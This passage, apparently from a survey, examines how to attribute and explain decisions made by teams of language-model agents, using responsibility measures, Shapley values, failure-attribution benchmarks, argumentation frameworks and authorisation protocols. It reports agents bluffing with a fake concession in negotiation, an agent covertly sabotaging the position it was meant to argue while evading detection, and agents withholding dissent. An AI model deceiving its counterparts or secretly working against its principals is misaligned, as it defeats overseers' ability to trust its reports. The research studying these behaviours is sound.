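| Test | Accuracy with text | Accuracy with hidden states | Seconds per run with text | Seconds per run with hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
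| Medical exam questions | 80.3% | 80.7% | 4,142 | 1,420 |
| School science questions | 95.9% | 95.6% | 5,125 | 1,136 |
| School mathematics | 93.8% | 95.2% | 3,729 | 1,952 |
| Programming | 81.1% | 86.5% | 4,062 | 1,285 |

Averaged over all their tests, hidden states improved accuracy by 2.8% with agents in a chain and 4.6% with specialists reporting to a summariser, and made the teams about four times as fast. In Du and colleagues' mathematics test, an agent trained on full written reasoning scored slightly higher (38.4%) than one that received hidden states (36.9%). So the main drawback of text is that it takes more time and computing power. That hardly matters when agents are negotiating a year-long contract, but it could rule out text for robots that have to coordinate several times a second.

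Requiring a short public message from agents that otherwise reason in hidden states may be the worst option, since it lowers accuracy and still leaves most of the reasoning unreadable. When agents with 8 billion weights reasoned in hidden states but could pass on only the last 128 tokens of a text, they answered 65.9% of the medical questions correctly, compared with 75.0% for teams that used text throughout and 75.3% for teams that used hidden states throughout.

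Readable messages can also mislead. They may not reflect what drove the agent, their words may have drifted from their usual meanings, or they may be bluffs. Lewis and colleagues found that their agents sometimes pretended to want an item that was worth nothing to them so that they could later give it up as a "compromise". Nobody had programmed the agents to bluff, and they did it in ordinary English. Anyone who quoted these messages to explain the deal would be describing a concession when the agent had given up nothing it valued.

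Plain language is still worth requiring where time allows, because people can check it against other evidence. For example, checking the agent's stored values would immediately reveal the false concession. To detect private meanings, the hospital could give the same messages to a model that had never trained with its agents and ask what each side was offering. If that model's interpretation doesn't match how the receiving agent acted, the pharmacist shouldn't rely on the ordinary meaning of the words either.

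## Which agent's contribution decided the outcome

Someone who can read every message and knows what the agents meant may still not know whose contribution mattered. The pharmacist may want to know which agent got the contract signed, at least to find out which office to complain to. Researchers have several ways to measure each agent's contribution, and the results can differ widely for the same decision.

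### How close each vote came to deciding

An agent is pivotal if a different choice by that agent alone would have changed the outcome. When the ward and finance agents outvote the pharmacy agent two to one to change the hospital's supplier, both are pivotal, because the hospital would have kept its supplier if either had voted the other way.

Now suppose all three agents vote to sign. If one of them switches, signing still wins by two to one, so no agent is pivotal. If only pivotal votes count as causes, then none of the three votes caused the decision, even though all of them were for signing.

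Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, measure how far an agent was from being pivotal. They take the smallest number *N* of other changes that would make the outcome depend on the agent, and define its degree of responsibility as

1 / (*N* + 1).

In the 3–0 vote, one other agent would have to switch before any given vote became decisive, so each agent's degree of responsibility is 1/2. A pivotal agent has a degree of 1, and an agent that voted against the outcome has 0. If a candidate wins by 11 votes to 0, each voter has a degree of 1/6, because five others would have to switch before that voter's vote became decisive. If the candidate wins by 6 to 5, each of the six winning voters has a degree of 1.

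These numbers add up to 1.5 in the 3–0 vote and to 6 in the 6–5 election, so they aren't shares of responsibility. The hospital should tell the pharmacist that the ward's vote would have decided the matter if one other vote had gone the other way, rather than that the ward's agent was "50% responsible". The measure seems to fit how people judge responsibility in groups. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* describes experiments by Gerstenberg and Lagnado in which it predicted those judgments better than a simple counterfactual test did.

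The result also depends on what the investigator includes in the model of events. In one of Chockler and Halpern's examples, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first. If the model includes only who threw, each of them has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. If it also includes whose rock hit the bottle, Billy's degree falls to 0. Something similar could happen if two agents both warned the ward's agent about a deadline. If a log shows which warning the ward's agent read before agreeing, the investigator might be able to clear one of the other two.

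Degree of responsibility ignores what an agent knew. Chockler and Halpern therefore define a degree of blame, which is the agent's expected degree of responsibility given its beliefs before it acted. Suppose ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, and none of them knows which one has the only rifle with live bullets. The marksman with that rifle has a responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a blame of 1/10. Blame can also be assessed using the beliefs an agent ought to have had. A doctor who prescribes a fatal drug without knowing its side effects has no blame according to his own beliefs, but a lawyer could argue that he should have looked up the side effects. Neither measure settles a moral question, since both leave out the agent's intentions and the other actions that were available.

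### How much power the rule gives each agent

Suppose the hospital gives finance two votes and the other offices one each, and requires three of the four votes to sign. The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, measures the power this gives each agent. It imagines the agents joining the "yes" side one at a time, in every possible order, and credits the agent that brings the total to three:

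| Order of joining | Running total of votes | Agent credited |
|---|---|---|
| Finance, ward, pharmacy | 2, 3, 4 | Ward |
| Finance, pharmacy, ward | 2, 3, 4 | Pharmacy |
| Ward, finance, pharmacy | 1, 3, 4 | Finance |
| Ward, pharmacy, finance | 1, 2, 4 | Finance |
| Pharmacy, finance, ward | 1, 3, 4 | Finance |
| Pharmacy, ward, finance | 1, 2, 4 | Finance |

Finance has half the votes, but it gets the credit in four of the six orders, so its value, or share of the power, is 2/3. The ward and the pharmacy each have a value of 1/6.

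The same idea works for any result that groups of agents can achieve. If *v*(*S*) is what a group *S* achieves by itself and *n* is the number of agents, agent *i* receives

φᵢ = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)],

summed over all groups *S* that don't include *i*. The second bracket is what the agent adds to the group, and the first is the share of orders in which exactly that group comes before it. Unlike degrees of responsibility, Shapley values always add up to what the whole team achieves.

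Suppose finance and the ward now vote to sign and the pharmacy votes against. The measures give quite different pictures:

| Agent | Vote | Pivotal | Degree of responsibility | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | Yes | Yes | 1 | 2/3 |
| Ward | Yes | Yes | 1 | 1/6 |
| Pharmacy | No | No | 0 | 1/6 |

The Shapley values depend only on the voting rule, so the pharmacy gets 1/6 even though it voted against the contract. They would help a pharmacist who thinks the rule is unfair to her office. If she wants to reverse this decision, the column of pivotal agents is more useful, because it shows that winning over either finance or the ward would be enough. If an investigator instead applied the formula to the votes actually cast, counting only "yes" votes, finance and the ward would get 1/2 each and the pharmacy nothing. Anyone who quotes a Shapley value therefore needs to say what the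 groups were supposed to achieve.

None of these numbers explains why an agent voted as it did. The ward's agent may have voted yes only because it had read finance's message, which the experiments on peer influence suggest can easily happen, but the table still counts its vote as an independent contribution. The budgets that Boehmer and colleagues assign to voters don't explain an agent's vote either.

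### When one message changes all the later ones

Changing one message in a negotiation could change every later message, so an investigator can't keep the rest of the record and recalculate the outcome, as they could after changing one ballot in a vote. For example, if finance's agent hadn't mentioned the midnight deadline in the opening round, the ward's agent might have asked for a trial period, and the pharmacy's agent might then have had time to bring up its cold room.

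She could rerun the negotiation without the warning and compare the results, but the difference would combine the warning's direct effect with its effect through the other agents' reactions. *Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2023) separates the two. In its example, an AI system suggests treatments for a patient with sepsis, and a clinician can override them. The AI suggests treatment C and the patient does badly, although suggesting treatment E would probably have led to a good outcome. That may be because E is the better treatment, or because the clinician would have overridden E with something else that worked. In the second case, the AI deserves little criticism for not suggesting E.

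To measure the effect that passes through the clinician, they compare three versions of events:

1. The AI suggests E, and everyone responds naturally.
2. The AI suggests C, as it did in reality.
3. The AI suggests C and makes the same later suggestions as in reality, but the clinician acts as she would have acted in version 1.

The effect through the clinician is the chance of a good outcome in version 3 minus the chance in version 2. In the hospital, version 3 would keep finance's deadline warning but have the ward's agent behave as if finance had never sent it. If the contract then failed, the warning had worked by changing how the ward's agent behaved.

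Such indirect effects were common in a simulation of sepsis treatment. In failed treatments, the researchers identified single actions that, if changed, would have raised the chance of success by at least 80 percentage points. When the clinician trusted the AI fairly well (0.6 on a scale up to 1), close to 40% of the AI's actions of this kind had an effect of more than 75 points through their influence on the clinician. Blaming the AI for all of these failures would overlook the clinician's part in them.

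The method needs strong assumptions, because two models can fit the same records of what happened perfectly and still give different answers about what would have happened otherwise. Triantafyllou and colleagues assume that an agent's possible actions have an order, and that a higher random draw never leads to an action lower in that order. In tests where they knew the true answer, small errors about the agents' behaviour had little effect on the estimates, but a wrong order could distort them considerably. An order may be plausible for moves on a grid, but it is hard to see how anyone could order all the messages a language model might write.

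A follow-up paper, *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024), splits the full effect of one action into parts. In one example, a clinician accepts the AI's recommendation at step 10 and the treatment later fails. If she had overridden it, the treatment would have succeeded with a probability of 0.82. Of that 0.82, about 0.45 comes from changes in the patient's state and 0.37 from what the AI and the clinician would have done afterwards. The researchers use the Shapley value to divide the 0.37 between the two, because the effects measured separately for each agent don't add up to the joint effect. In their tests, the discrepancy was as high as 95%.

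They suggest using the result to assign blame. A clinician can be expected to foresee how her action affects the patient, but perhaps not how an unfamiliar AI will respond to it. Leaving out the AI's responses would reduce her blame to 73.5% of the total.

Another experiment shows a weakness in using the method for negotiations. A language model acted as planner and told two trained agents which objects to carry where. The researchers forced one carrier to pick up a green object instead of a pink one, and the planner then sent that carrier to the green delivery point. The method credited the carrier with the entire effect that passed through agents and the planner with none, because only the carriers could change anything in the environment. That may be reasonable for deliveries, but by the same logic a mediating agent with no vote would get no credit for a deal, even if it had persuaded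 all the others to accept it.

### The price of trying every group

To calculate Shapley values for a negotiation, an investigator needs to know what every possible group of agents would have agreed without the others. Ten agents form 2¹⁰ = 1,024 groups, counting the empty one. Language-model agents can reach different results from the same starting point, so each group has to negotiate several times. At twenty runs per group, explaining a single decision takes 20,480 negotiations.

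Even twenty runs give only a rough estimate. If a group signs half the time, the standard error is about 11 percentage points, so small contributions would be too small to detect. The investigator could test a random sample of groups, which takes fewer runs but is less precise. Or she could remove one agent at a time, which takes only 200 runs plus 20 with the full team. But this has the same problem as with the 3–0 vote: if two agents both pass on the deadline, removing either one changes nothing, so both look irrelevant.

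It also isn't obvious what removing an agent means. If the hospital requires all three offices to consent, an investigator who removes the pharmacy's agent has to decide whether to count it as consenting, count it as refusing, or replace it with a more neutral agent. Each choice gives different Shapley values.

### Credit for three trading agents

With only three agents, Shapley values can be calculated exactly. *Market Regime Council for Dynamic Credit Assignment in Multi-Agent LLM Decision Systems* (Pei, Ge and colleagues, 2026) presents a team of language-model agents that invests in 13 cryptocurrencies. One agent studies prices, another studies blockchain activity, and the third studies the wider economy and market sentiment. Each agent, each pair and the full team propose a portfolio every day. The system scores these seven groups by their past returns, calculates Shapley values from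 the scores, and uses them to set each agent's weight.

The results for the whole test period make a good worked example. The Sharpe ratio, one part of the system's score, compares an investment's average return with how much that return fluctuates:

| Group | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|
| Prices | 1.54 |
| Blockchain | 1.18 |
| Economy | 0.83 |
| Prices and blockchain | 1.34 |
| Prices and economy | 1.10 |
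| Blockchain and economy | 0.98 |
| All three | 1.33 |

Putting these ratios into the Shapley formula gives 0.70 for the price agent, 0.46 for the blockchain agent and 0.17 for the economy agent, which add up to the team's 1.33.

The ratio fell every time the economy agent joined others: from 1.54 to 1.10, from 1.18 to 0.98, and from 1.34 to 1.33. Its Shapley value is positive only because the formula also counts the orders in which it comes first, where it adds 0.83 compared with having no portfolio at all. An investor would probably conclude from the positive value that the agent had helped a little, but a positive Shapley value doesn't guarantee that the team was better off with the agent.

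The system adjusts the Shapley values before using them as weights. It sets negative values to zero, mixes in equal weights while there is little data, adjusts for market conditions, and sometimes gives extra weight to an agent that is doing much better than the others. An explanation of a trade would have to include these steps, which the system records. Before trading costs, the system returned 440% over 1,037 trading days, compared with 280% for holding all 13 currencies in equal amounts. With everything else held fixed, weighting the agents by Shapley-based weights also did better than weighting them equally in all five runs.

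These results suggest that the shares are useful for deciding how much to rely on each agent. They are less useful for explaining a single trade, because they summarise past performance. For example, if the economy agent's argument persuaded the team to hold cash one Tuesday, its share that day would not show this.

### Finding the agent behind a failure

Most work on language-model teams addresses the narrower question of which agent caused a team to fail at a task, and at which step. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the benchmark Who&When for this purpose, with failure logs from 127 teams that tried to answer real-world questions. The paper defines an error as decisive if replacing that action with a correct one would have turned the failure into a success, and counts only the earliest if there are several.

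Three experts spent a total of 84 hours labelling the logs. They were unsure about 15 to 30% of their labels and discussed these until they agreed. The labels are therefore careful judgments about what a correction would have changed, which are weaker evidence than reruns.

The researchers then had language models find the errors by reading the whole log, by going through it step by step, or by repeatedly splitting it and choosing the half they judged to contain the mistake. At best, the models identified the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step 14.2% of the time. Cha, Weon and Kang (2026), in *Knowledge-Based Zero-Replay Debugging of Multi-Agent LLM Traces*, list step accuracies of 14 to 52% for language-model judges on the same benchmark. There may have been progress, but a hospital still couldn't safely rely on these judgments to blame an agent.

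Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues (2026), in *POIROT*, asked the agents themselves. A language model lists every component that could be at fault, including software, equipment and people. Each agent then reviews the session, writes a report on its own conduct and that of the others, and votes privately on who caused the failure. The researchers also tested versions in which the agents read one another's reports before voting, or read them and then questioned one another. They used part of Who&When and two new tests, a rehabilitation clinic and a trading firm, in which they had planted the faults and so knew the culprits for certain. With the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the shares of correct answers were:

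| Test | Single judge | Independent votes | Votes after reading reports | Votes after questioning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | 30.6% | 55.4% | 57.9% | 57.9% |
| Rehabilitation clinic | 17.3% | 63.3% | 58.0% | 42.0% |
| Trading firm | 53.9% | 85.3% | 36.3% | 66.7% |

Independent votes beat the single judge in all nine combinations of model and test, although they used 5 to 23 times as much text in the two new tests. Picking an agent at random would have been right about 36% of the time, given the size of the Who&When teams, so an accuracy of 55.4% is a real but limited improvement.

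In the trading firm, sharing the reports made the agents much worse at singling out the culprit. One analyst's data contained a harmless oddity, financial results from after the simulated date, and most reports mentioned it. After reading them, many agents kept the real culprit in their vote but added this analyst, who then received at least as many votes as the culprit. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues conclude that the agents had begun looking for anything unusual instead of the cause of the failure. A hospital that questions its agents about a decision should therefore question them separately.

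The comparison probably makes the voting method look better than it is, because the count uses the true number of faulty components, which a real investigator wouldn't know. The method also struggled with sabotage. In one scenario, an agent assigned to argue for an investment quietly undermined the case for it, and the full version of the method, with shared reports and questioning, identified this agent in only 3 of 51 runs. An agent that pretends to negotiate for the pharmacy while working against it might be just as hard to catch.

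### Rerunning a team with one change

The agents' votes are still opinions about the cause. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Efficient and Explainable Communication Topologies for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, test causes directly by blocking the messages from one agent to another and running the team again. If *Q*(*G*) is the team's score with all its channels and *Q*(*G* − *e*) its score without channel *e*, the channel's contribution is

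*Q*(*G*) − *Q*(*G* − *e*).

Removing a channel often leaves the score unchanged, so the method also runs each version, with and without the channel, five times to check whether the final answers become less consistent. It then trains a model to predict which channels matter, which avoids further reruns for new teams.

In the hospital, an engineer could block the messages from finance's agent to the ward's agent and see whether the ward's agent still agrees to sign, but two features of the method would need to change first. The method sets negative contributions to zero because it is meant to find the channels that help a team succeed. A channel that carried a misleading warning and spoiled the decision would therefore look unimportant, even though the pharmacist needs to know about it. The method also blocks only one channel at a time, so two channels with the same warning could both appear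 to make no difference.

Cha and colleagues judge an event's influence by rerunning the agents' work without it. An event can be a message, a tool call or a note in an agent's memory. A log with hundreds of events would need hundreds of reruns, so they trained a program to predict which removals would matter most. It uses 13 features of each event, including how well connected it is to other events. On kinds of tasks it hadn't seen in training, its top five picks included 93% of the most influential events on average, compared with 74% for picking the best-connected events.

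In a separate comparison, picking the last five events found only 29% of the influential ones, while random picks found 45%. These results are a reason to start before the end of the transcript when trying to explain why agents agreed. However, the logs came mainly from question answering, arithmetic, summarising and programming. Influence may be distributed differently in a negotiation, where a final offer can matter a great deal.

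### Decisions with no right answer

Explaining a decision is different from finding a fault, which under Zhang and colleagues' definition requires a failure and a correct action that would have prevented it. Contract Q gave the hospital a gain of 8 and the supplier a gain of 4. It was neither a success nor a failure in this sense, and neither side had a "correct" offer to make.

Even when a group fails, a mistake is often a poor explanation. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, compared 3,211 failed debates between agents with 500 successful ones. They found at least one error in 91.2% of the successful debates, and reasoning errors were equally common in both groups, at 35%. The groups differed mainly in what agents did after the errors. Agents kept to a wrong view of the problem in 60% of failed debates and 8% of successful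 ones, and they agreed too early in 71% of failed debates and 20% of successful ones. Blaming the earliest decisive error singles out the agent that made it, but the other agents' failure to correct it may explain the outcome better.

The objection doesn't defeat the whole approach. Testing whether a change affects the outcome requires only an outcome, such as a signature or a price. Degrees of responsibility, Shapley values and agent-specific effects all work without a right answer. But without one, there is no obvious replacement for an agent's action. The pharmacist could ask what would have happened if finance's agent had not mentioned the deadline, or if it had said that nobody had confirmed the deadline. The ward might have signed in one case and not in the other, so the answer has to specify the alternative.

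Checking whether a method works is also harder when nobody knows the true cause. Researchers could introduce a known cause, as Dellibarda Varela and colleagues did with faults. For example, researchers could give one agent a false deadline in half of its negotiations, confirm that this changes the deals, and see which methods trace the change back to that agent.

A greater difficulty is that these numbers are much more useful for explaining whether there is a deal than for explaining its terms. Either side could have refused contract Q, so both were pivotal and each has a degree of responsibility of 1. Neither could have gained anything alone, so each has a Shapley value of 6, half of the total gain. These values would be the same if the hospital had gained 4 and the supplier 8. To explain the split, an investigator has to vary the factors that shape the terms, such as the patience settings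 and models in Liang and Xu's experiments, and compare the resulting contracts. If the supplier's share depends on its agent's patience setting, the person who chose that setting may be the best answer to who decided the outcome.

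## Protocols that tie a decision to stated grounds

Rerunning a negotiation to find what caused its outcome takes a lot of computation, and the work starts only after someone asks for an explanation. An organisation can instead require agents to state their grounds while they negotiate, in a form that other agents or a program can check. Wang and Yang used a light version of this in medical debates, asking for claims and grounds only through the agents' instructions. Some protocols also block a decision that lacks suitable grounds.

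### Arguments that attack each other

In an ordinary exchange of offers, the pharmacy's agent can refuse a contract without giving a reason. In argumentation-based negotiation, agents exchange reasons along with their offers. If the pharmacy's agent objects that its cold room is full, finance's agent can offer to pay for a refrigerator, or show that the old stock will be gone before the new syringes arrive.

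To work out which arguments survive such an exchange, researchers often use a model that the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung published in 1995. It is a graph (𝒜, ℛ), where 𝒜 is a set of arguments and ℛ lists which argument attacks which. Suppose the hospital's agents have put forward three arguments:

- *a*: We should sign because the supplier is cheaper.
- *b*: We should not use this supplier because it failed an audit.
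- *c*: The audit doesn't count because the inspectorate overturned it.

Here *b* attacks *a*, and *c* attacks *b*. A set of arguments is conflict-free if no member attacks another. A set defends an argument if it attacks every attacker of that argument. A set is admissible if it is conflict-free and defends all its members, and complete if it also contains every argument it defends.

Nothing attacks *c*, so every complete set must contain it. Its attack on *b* rules out *b* and defends *a*, so *a* belongs in the set too. The only complete set is therefore {*a*, *c*}, and the hospital should sign. An explanation of the decision can list these steps, and anyone can repeat them.

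The result depends on which arguments the agents have raised. If the pharmacy's agent adds *d*, that the inspectorate has since withdrawn its ruling on the audit, then *d* defeats *c*, so *b* is accepted again and *a* is rejected. The accepted set is now {*b*, *d*}, and the hospital shouldn't sign. Someone who receives the first explanation should therefore ask whether any relevant arguments were left out.

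A graph can also leave a dispute unresolved. If "sign, because it is cheaper" and "don't sign, because the cold room is full" attack each other, each argument is a complete set by itself, and so is the empty set. In Dung's model, the largest complete sets are called preferred and the smallest is called grounded. Here the two preferred sets support opposite decisions, and the grounded set contains neither argument.

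### A house that decides whether to call the police

Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre (2019), in *Building Jiminy Cricket*, use moral values to choose between such sets. In their example, a smart home detects that a teenager is smoking marijuana, which is illegal there. It can do nothing, tell the parents, or also call the police. Agents represent the family, the manufacturer and the law, and the system builds five arguments from their rules and its own observations:

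| Argument | Source | Claim | Values |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Parents | Tell the parents and not the police | Health, responsibility, autonomy |
| B | Law | Call the police, because this is illegal | Health, legality |
| C | Manufacturer | Don't report customers to the police | Good of customers, privacy |
| D | Child | Medical use doesn't count as illegal | None |
| E | Observation | The use is recreational | None |

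A and B attack each other, and so do B and C. D attacks B, and E attacks D. Nothing attacks E, so D cannot be accepted, which leaves two preferred sets, {B, E} and {A, C, E}.

The system then compares their values. The example ranks legality first, followed by responsibility, privacy, autonomy, the good of customers and health. Under what Liao and colleagues call the democratic principle, one set is at least as good as another if, for every value in the other set, it contains one that ranks at least as high. {B, E} contains legality, which outranks every value in the other set, so the house calls the police.

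To explain the decision, the system first derives it from the observation and the legal rules, then reports that {B, E} did best on the values. Finally, it states that attackers A and C are rejected because B is accepted, and that attacker D is rejected because E is accepted.

The last part explains little. If the system had chosen the other set, it could have reported just as correctly that B was rejected because A was accepted. The choice depends on the ranking of values and the rule for comparing sets. Liao and colleagues also describe an elitist principle, which for a ranking like this one compares only the lowest value in each set. Both sets contain health, the lowest value of all, so they tie, and the principle gives no reason to prefer calling the police. Parents who ask why the police came should be told the ranking, the comparison rule and who chose them.

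Liao and colleagues take the ranking as given and call choosing it an open problem. They suggest that users could set the ranking themselves if the system isn't critical. They also want explanations to include the sets that lost, which would help the parents see that putting autonomy first would have reversed the decision.

*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes a later, more gradual procedure for the system, which its designers call *Jiminy*. The system first checks whether the stakeholders' arguments alone resolve the conflict. If they don't, it combines the stakeholders' rules and tries again. If that also fails, it applies rules about which stakeholder takes precedence in the situation. An explanation can then include which step resolved the conflict, and the parents would probably react differently to losing an argument than to being outranked.

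When a program decides by computing the accepted set, the graph is a faithful explanation, because anyone can delete an argument and recompute the decision. This isn't true of language-model agents that talk until they agree. Another model would have to extract the arguments and attacks from their messages, and missing a single attack can reverse the result, as *d* did. Even a perfect graph would only justify their decision, not explain how they reached it, unless they had agreed to be bound by the graph.

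### Attaching the grounds to the action

Esterhuyse, Müller and van Binsbergen (2025), in *JustAct*, present a framework for organisations that work together under different rules, such as hospitals that share medical data. It has three main elements:

- An agreement is a set of rules that all the agents currently accept.
- A statement is a message in which one agent contributes facts or rules under its own name.
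- An action comes with the agreement it relies on and the statements its actor has chosen to support it. The first version of the framework called this collection a justification.

An action is permitted if it is based, sourced and valid. It is based if the agreement it relies on is in force, sourced if the named authors made all the statements, and valid if the agreement and the statements together don't imply an error. For example, the agreement can include a rule that produces an error whenever someone reads data without the owner's authorisation.

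Every observer who runs these checks gets the same answer. Esterhuyse and colleagues also gave a computer-checked proof that later statements can't turn a permitted action into a prohibited one. Any changes the agents make to the agreement affect only future actions.

In their worked case, a data scientist called Amy wants to know how many patients a hospital, St. Antonius, has:

1. SURF, a research institute, states that it has made a program that counts entries.
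2. Amy states a task, which is to run this program on the hospital's patient data.
3. The hospital states that it has the data and controls them.
4. The hospital prefers to run the task itself because the data are so sensitive. It authorises itself, attaches the statements by SURF, Amy and itself, and runs the program.
5. Amy states that she wants to read the result. The count comes from patient data, so the agreement requires the hospital's authorisation. She could physically read the number already, but everyone could tell that this wasn't permitted, so she waits.
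6. The hospital authorises her, and she reads the number.

If a patient asks why Amy could see this number, anyone can check in the record that the agreement required the hospital's authorisation and that the hospital gave it. But the record doesn't include the hospital's reason, which was that a bare count isn't sensitive. In another scenario, the hospital refuses to run an outsider's untrusted program on its own machines, and SURF accepts the risk instead. They settle this outside the system, and the record shows only who ran what. Organisations can put more of their reasons on record by stating general rules. For instance, the hospital can publish the conditions under which institutes it trusts may use its data without asking each time.

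Letting the actor choose its statements protects it from nuisance claims, but also lets it ignore serious objections. For example, a user called Dan states that he controls the patient data. Nobody needs this statement, so nobody attaches it to an action, and it has no effect. In Dung's graphs, an unanswered objection defeats an argument, whereas in *JustAct* an agent can stop an action only by withholding something the actor needs. If the syringe contract required the pharmacy's authorisation, the pharmacy's agent could block it by staying silent, and the record would contain no reason. If the contract didn't require this, finance's agent could sign it and leave the cold room out of its justification.

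### Offers in a fixed format

Agents from different companies can exchange messages through shared protocols such as Google's Agent2Agent (A2A). These protocols deliver messages but don't check whether an offer makes sense. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) adds typed messages, which have a fixed set of fields. An offer must include its turn number, the proposed shares and the deadline. An acceptance must name the exact offer it accepts, and an agent that walks away must give a reason code. A program checks each message before delivery, returns any that break the rules, and logs everything.

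Such protocols remove some basic doubts about what the agents agreed. In one set of 30 free-text negotiations, Albayaydh and Zhao's software counted three failures, but when they read the transcripts, they found that two of the three had clearly ended in agreement. One agent had described "the agreed-upon allocation" without using the word "accept".

Typed messages made the record of the negotiations much clearer but improved the deals less, and the deals were still far from the best available. Two agents divided 100 units each of two goods. Each agent valued one good twice as much as the other good, and they preferred different goods. The best deal gives each agent all of its preferred good and is worth 400 points in total. Splitting both goods equally is worth 300, or 75% of the maximum. With two Llama models, completed deals in free text averaged 75% and 76% of the maximum. With typed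 and checked messages, every negotiation ended in a deal, and the averages were 78% and 83%.

One experiment used an auction to test whether agents behave as the rules of a mechanism assume. Three agents submitted sealed bids, and the highest bidder won but paid only the second-highest bid. Under this rule, an agent can't do better than bidding its true value. If the item is worth 90 to it, a bid of 75 could lose to a bid of 80, and a bid of 100 could leave it paying 95. The agent with the highest value won all 30 auctions with both models. But Llama 4 Scout bid 90 every time, while the smaller Llama 3.1 bid 90 only once, and its bids ranged from 75 to 100.

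It would be correct to explain that the winner valued the item most for both models, but wrong to cite the smaller model's bid as the item's value to the agent, even though the bid was recorded accurately. Albayaydh and Zhao point out that if a company changed its agent's model, the agent could stop bidding truthfully without any sign of it in the protocol. The two models are old, and newer ones may well bid truthfully, but a company would have to test this. In a harder task, three agents had to agree on how to divide five jobs and succeeded in only 1 of 24 attempts, so the experiment provides little evidence about larger groups.

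### Signed limits on what an agent may buy

Payments need stronger evidence, because a merchant has to know that a customer really gave an agent permission to buy. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines signed authorisations called mandates. When the customer isn't present, a purchase works roughly like this:

1. The customer approves an open mandate, which sets limits such as a budget. She does this on a screen that no language model controls. The mandate includes the agent's public key, so other agents can't use it.
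2. The agent puts together an order, and the merchant signs it.
3. The agent signs a closed mandate for that order. The mandate contains a hash, a short code computed from the order that would no longer match if anyone changed it.
4. Ordinary software at the merchant checks the order against the customer's limits. The companies that handle the payment do the same with a separate payment mandate.
5. The merchant and the payment processor return receipts.

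In a dispute, an investigator recomputes the hashes and checks that the mandates and receipts match. Google contributed the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets standards for secure logins. The alliance's chief technology officer, Kaushik, says such evidence should show what the user authorised, what the agent was allowed to do, and whether the transaction stayed within those bounds.

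These protocols all concern authority. Suppose a hospital's manager signs an open mandate for syringes costing up to €20,000, and the agent buys some for €19,500. The mandates show that the agent kept to the budget, but not why it passed over a supplier who charged €17,000. They may not even show whether the hospital got what it wanted. Stone (2026) points out in *ADRP*, a draft protocol for such disputes, that proof of what an agent did isn't proof that it fulfilled its instructions.

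### Keeping the refusals

A record of the final contract tells the pharmacist little about who opposed it. Cooper and Velásquez (2026), in *Narration-of-Thought*, designed a discussion that keeps refusals on file. Three agents discuss a moral dilemma from the viewpoints of the person who decides, the person most affected and a third party:

1. Each agent writes a statement that covers the people involved, the likely consequences and what remains uncertain.
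2. The agents respond to each other and restate their positions.
3. Another language model, the moderator, drafts a compromise. Each agent accepts it, asks for a change or rejects it.
4. The moderator revises the draft to address all the requests, and each agent votes yes or no.

When agents only debated and chose from a fixed list of actions, 6% of debates ended in full agreement. No agent rejected the moderator's first draft, but no group fully agreed on it, because every agent wanted a different change. The final vote was unanimous in 78 of the 82 debates that reached one.

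Only 4 of the 246 votes were refusals, all from the affected person or the third party in cases where a concession to one agent harmed another. For example, the agent for a senior colleague refused in a dilemma about a whistleblower at a drug company. A reader of the record can see who lost and what they stood to lose, which a bare result of "agreed" would hide.

The near-unanimity may be misleading. Cooper and Velásquez take a yes vote as a sign that an agent has revised its position, but Ni and Zou conclude from their experiments that convergence can overstate agreement, because some agents still represent the view they abandoned. A yes-or-no vote also leaves no room for reservations, so the requests for changes in the third step may be more informative than the votes. An agent that plays a future pedestrian can't agree to anything on a pedestrian's behalf, and Cooper and Velásquez warn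 that this kind of convergence isn't the consent of the people concerned.

If there are no objections on file, the agents may have kept quiet about their disagreements. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, list withholding dissent as one of four behaviours that researchers have repeatedly observed in language-model agents. When they told agents not to withhold dissent, discussion improved accuracy more. A hospital that instructs its agents to state their objections may therefore get better decisions as well as a better record. Discussion also helped more with the models' reasoning turned off, because reasoning made agents less willing to reconsider a minority answer. However, an investigator would want that reasoning on file.

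### One agent that writes for the rest

A pharmacist may not want to read three positions, three votes and a list of requested changes, so some systems have one agent read everything and write a single account. Bandara, Hewa and colleagues (2025) propose such a system in *Towards Responsible and Explainable AI Agents with Consensus-Driven Reasoning*. Several different models answer the same question without seeing one another's answers, and the system stores these answers word for word. A consolidating agent then compares them, prefers findings that several models support, treats findings from only one model with caution, and writes the result.

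Bandara and colleagues criticise systems in which the model that made a decision also writes the explanation. This criticism also applies to their own consolidating agent, which does both. The advantage of their design is that people can compare the agent's explanation with the stored answers.

In one of their examples, three models graded gum inflammation in a photograph of a patient's teeth from 1 (mild) to 3 (severe). All three reported on the upper jaw, but only the Llama model reported on the lower one. The consolidating agent expressed high confidence in mild to moderate inflammation of the upper jaw. It called the findings for the lower jaw "less reliable due to model disagreement" and recommended a second look.

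According to the recorded observation of the patient, the Llama model correctly identified all six inflamed teeth in the lower jaw and graded four of them correctly. Four of the six were severely inflamed, worse than any tooth in the upper jaw. The advice to take a second look was good, but the reason given was wrong, because the other two models had reported nothing about the lower jaw rather than disagreeing about it. The consolidating agent also repeated the Llama model's mistake of listing an upper tooth among the lower ones.

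The preference for majorities did help once, when the agent doubted the Llama model's lone report of severe inflammation at another upper tooth. The observation doesn't support that report. But the preference is better suited to models that all look at the same picture than to agents with different jobs. Only the pharmacy's agent knows the state of the cold room, so its objection will always be a lone finding, and a consolidating agent with these instructions might give it less weight for that reason.

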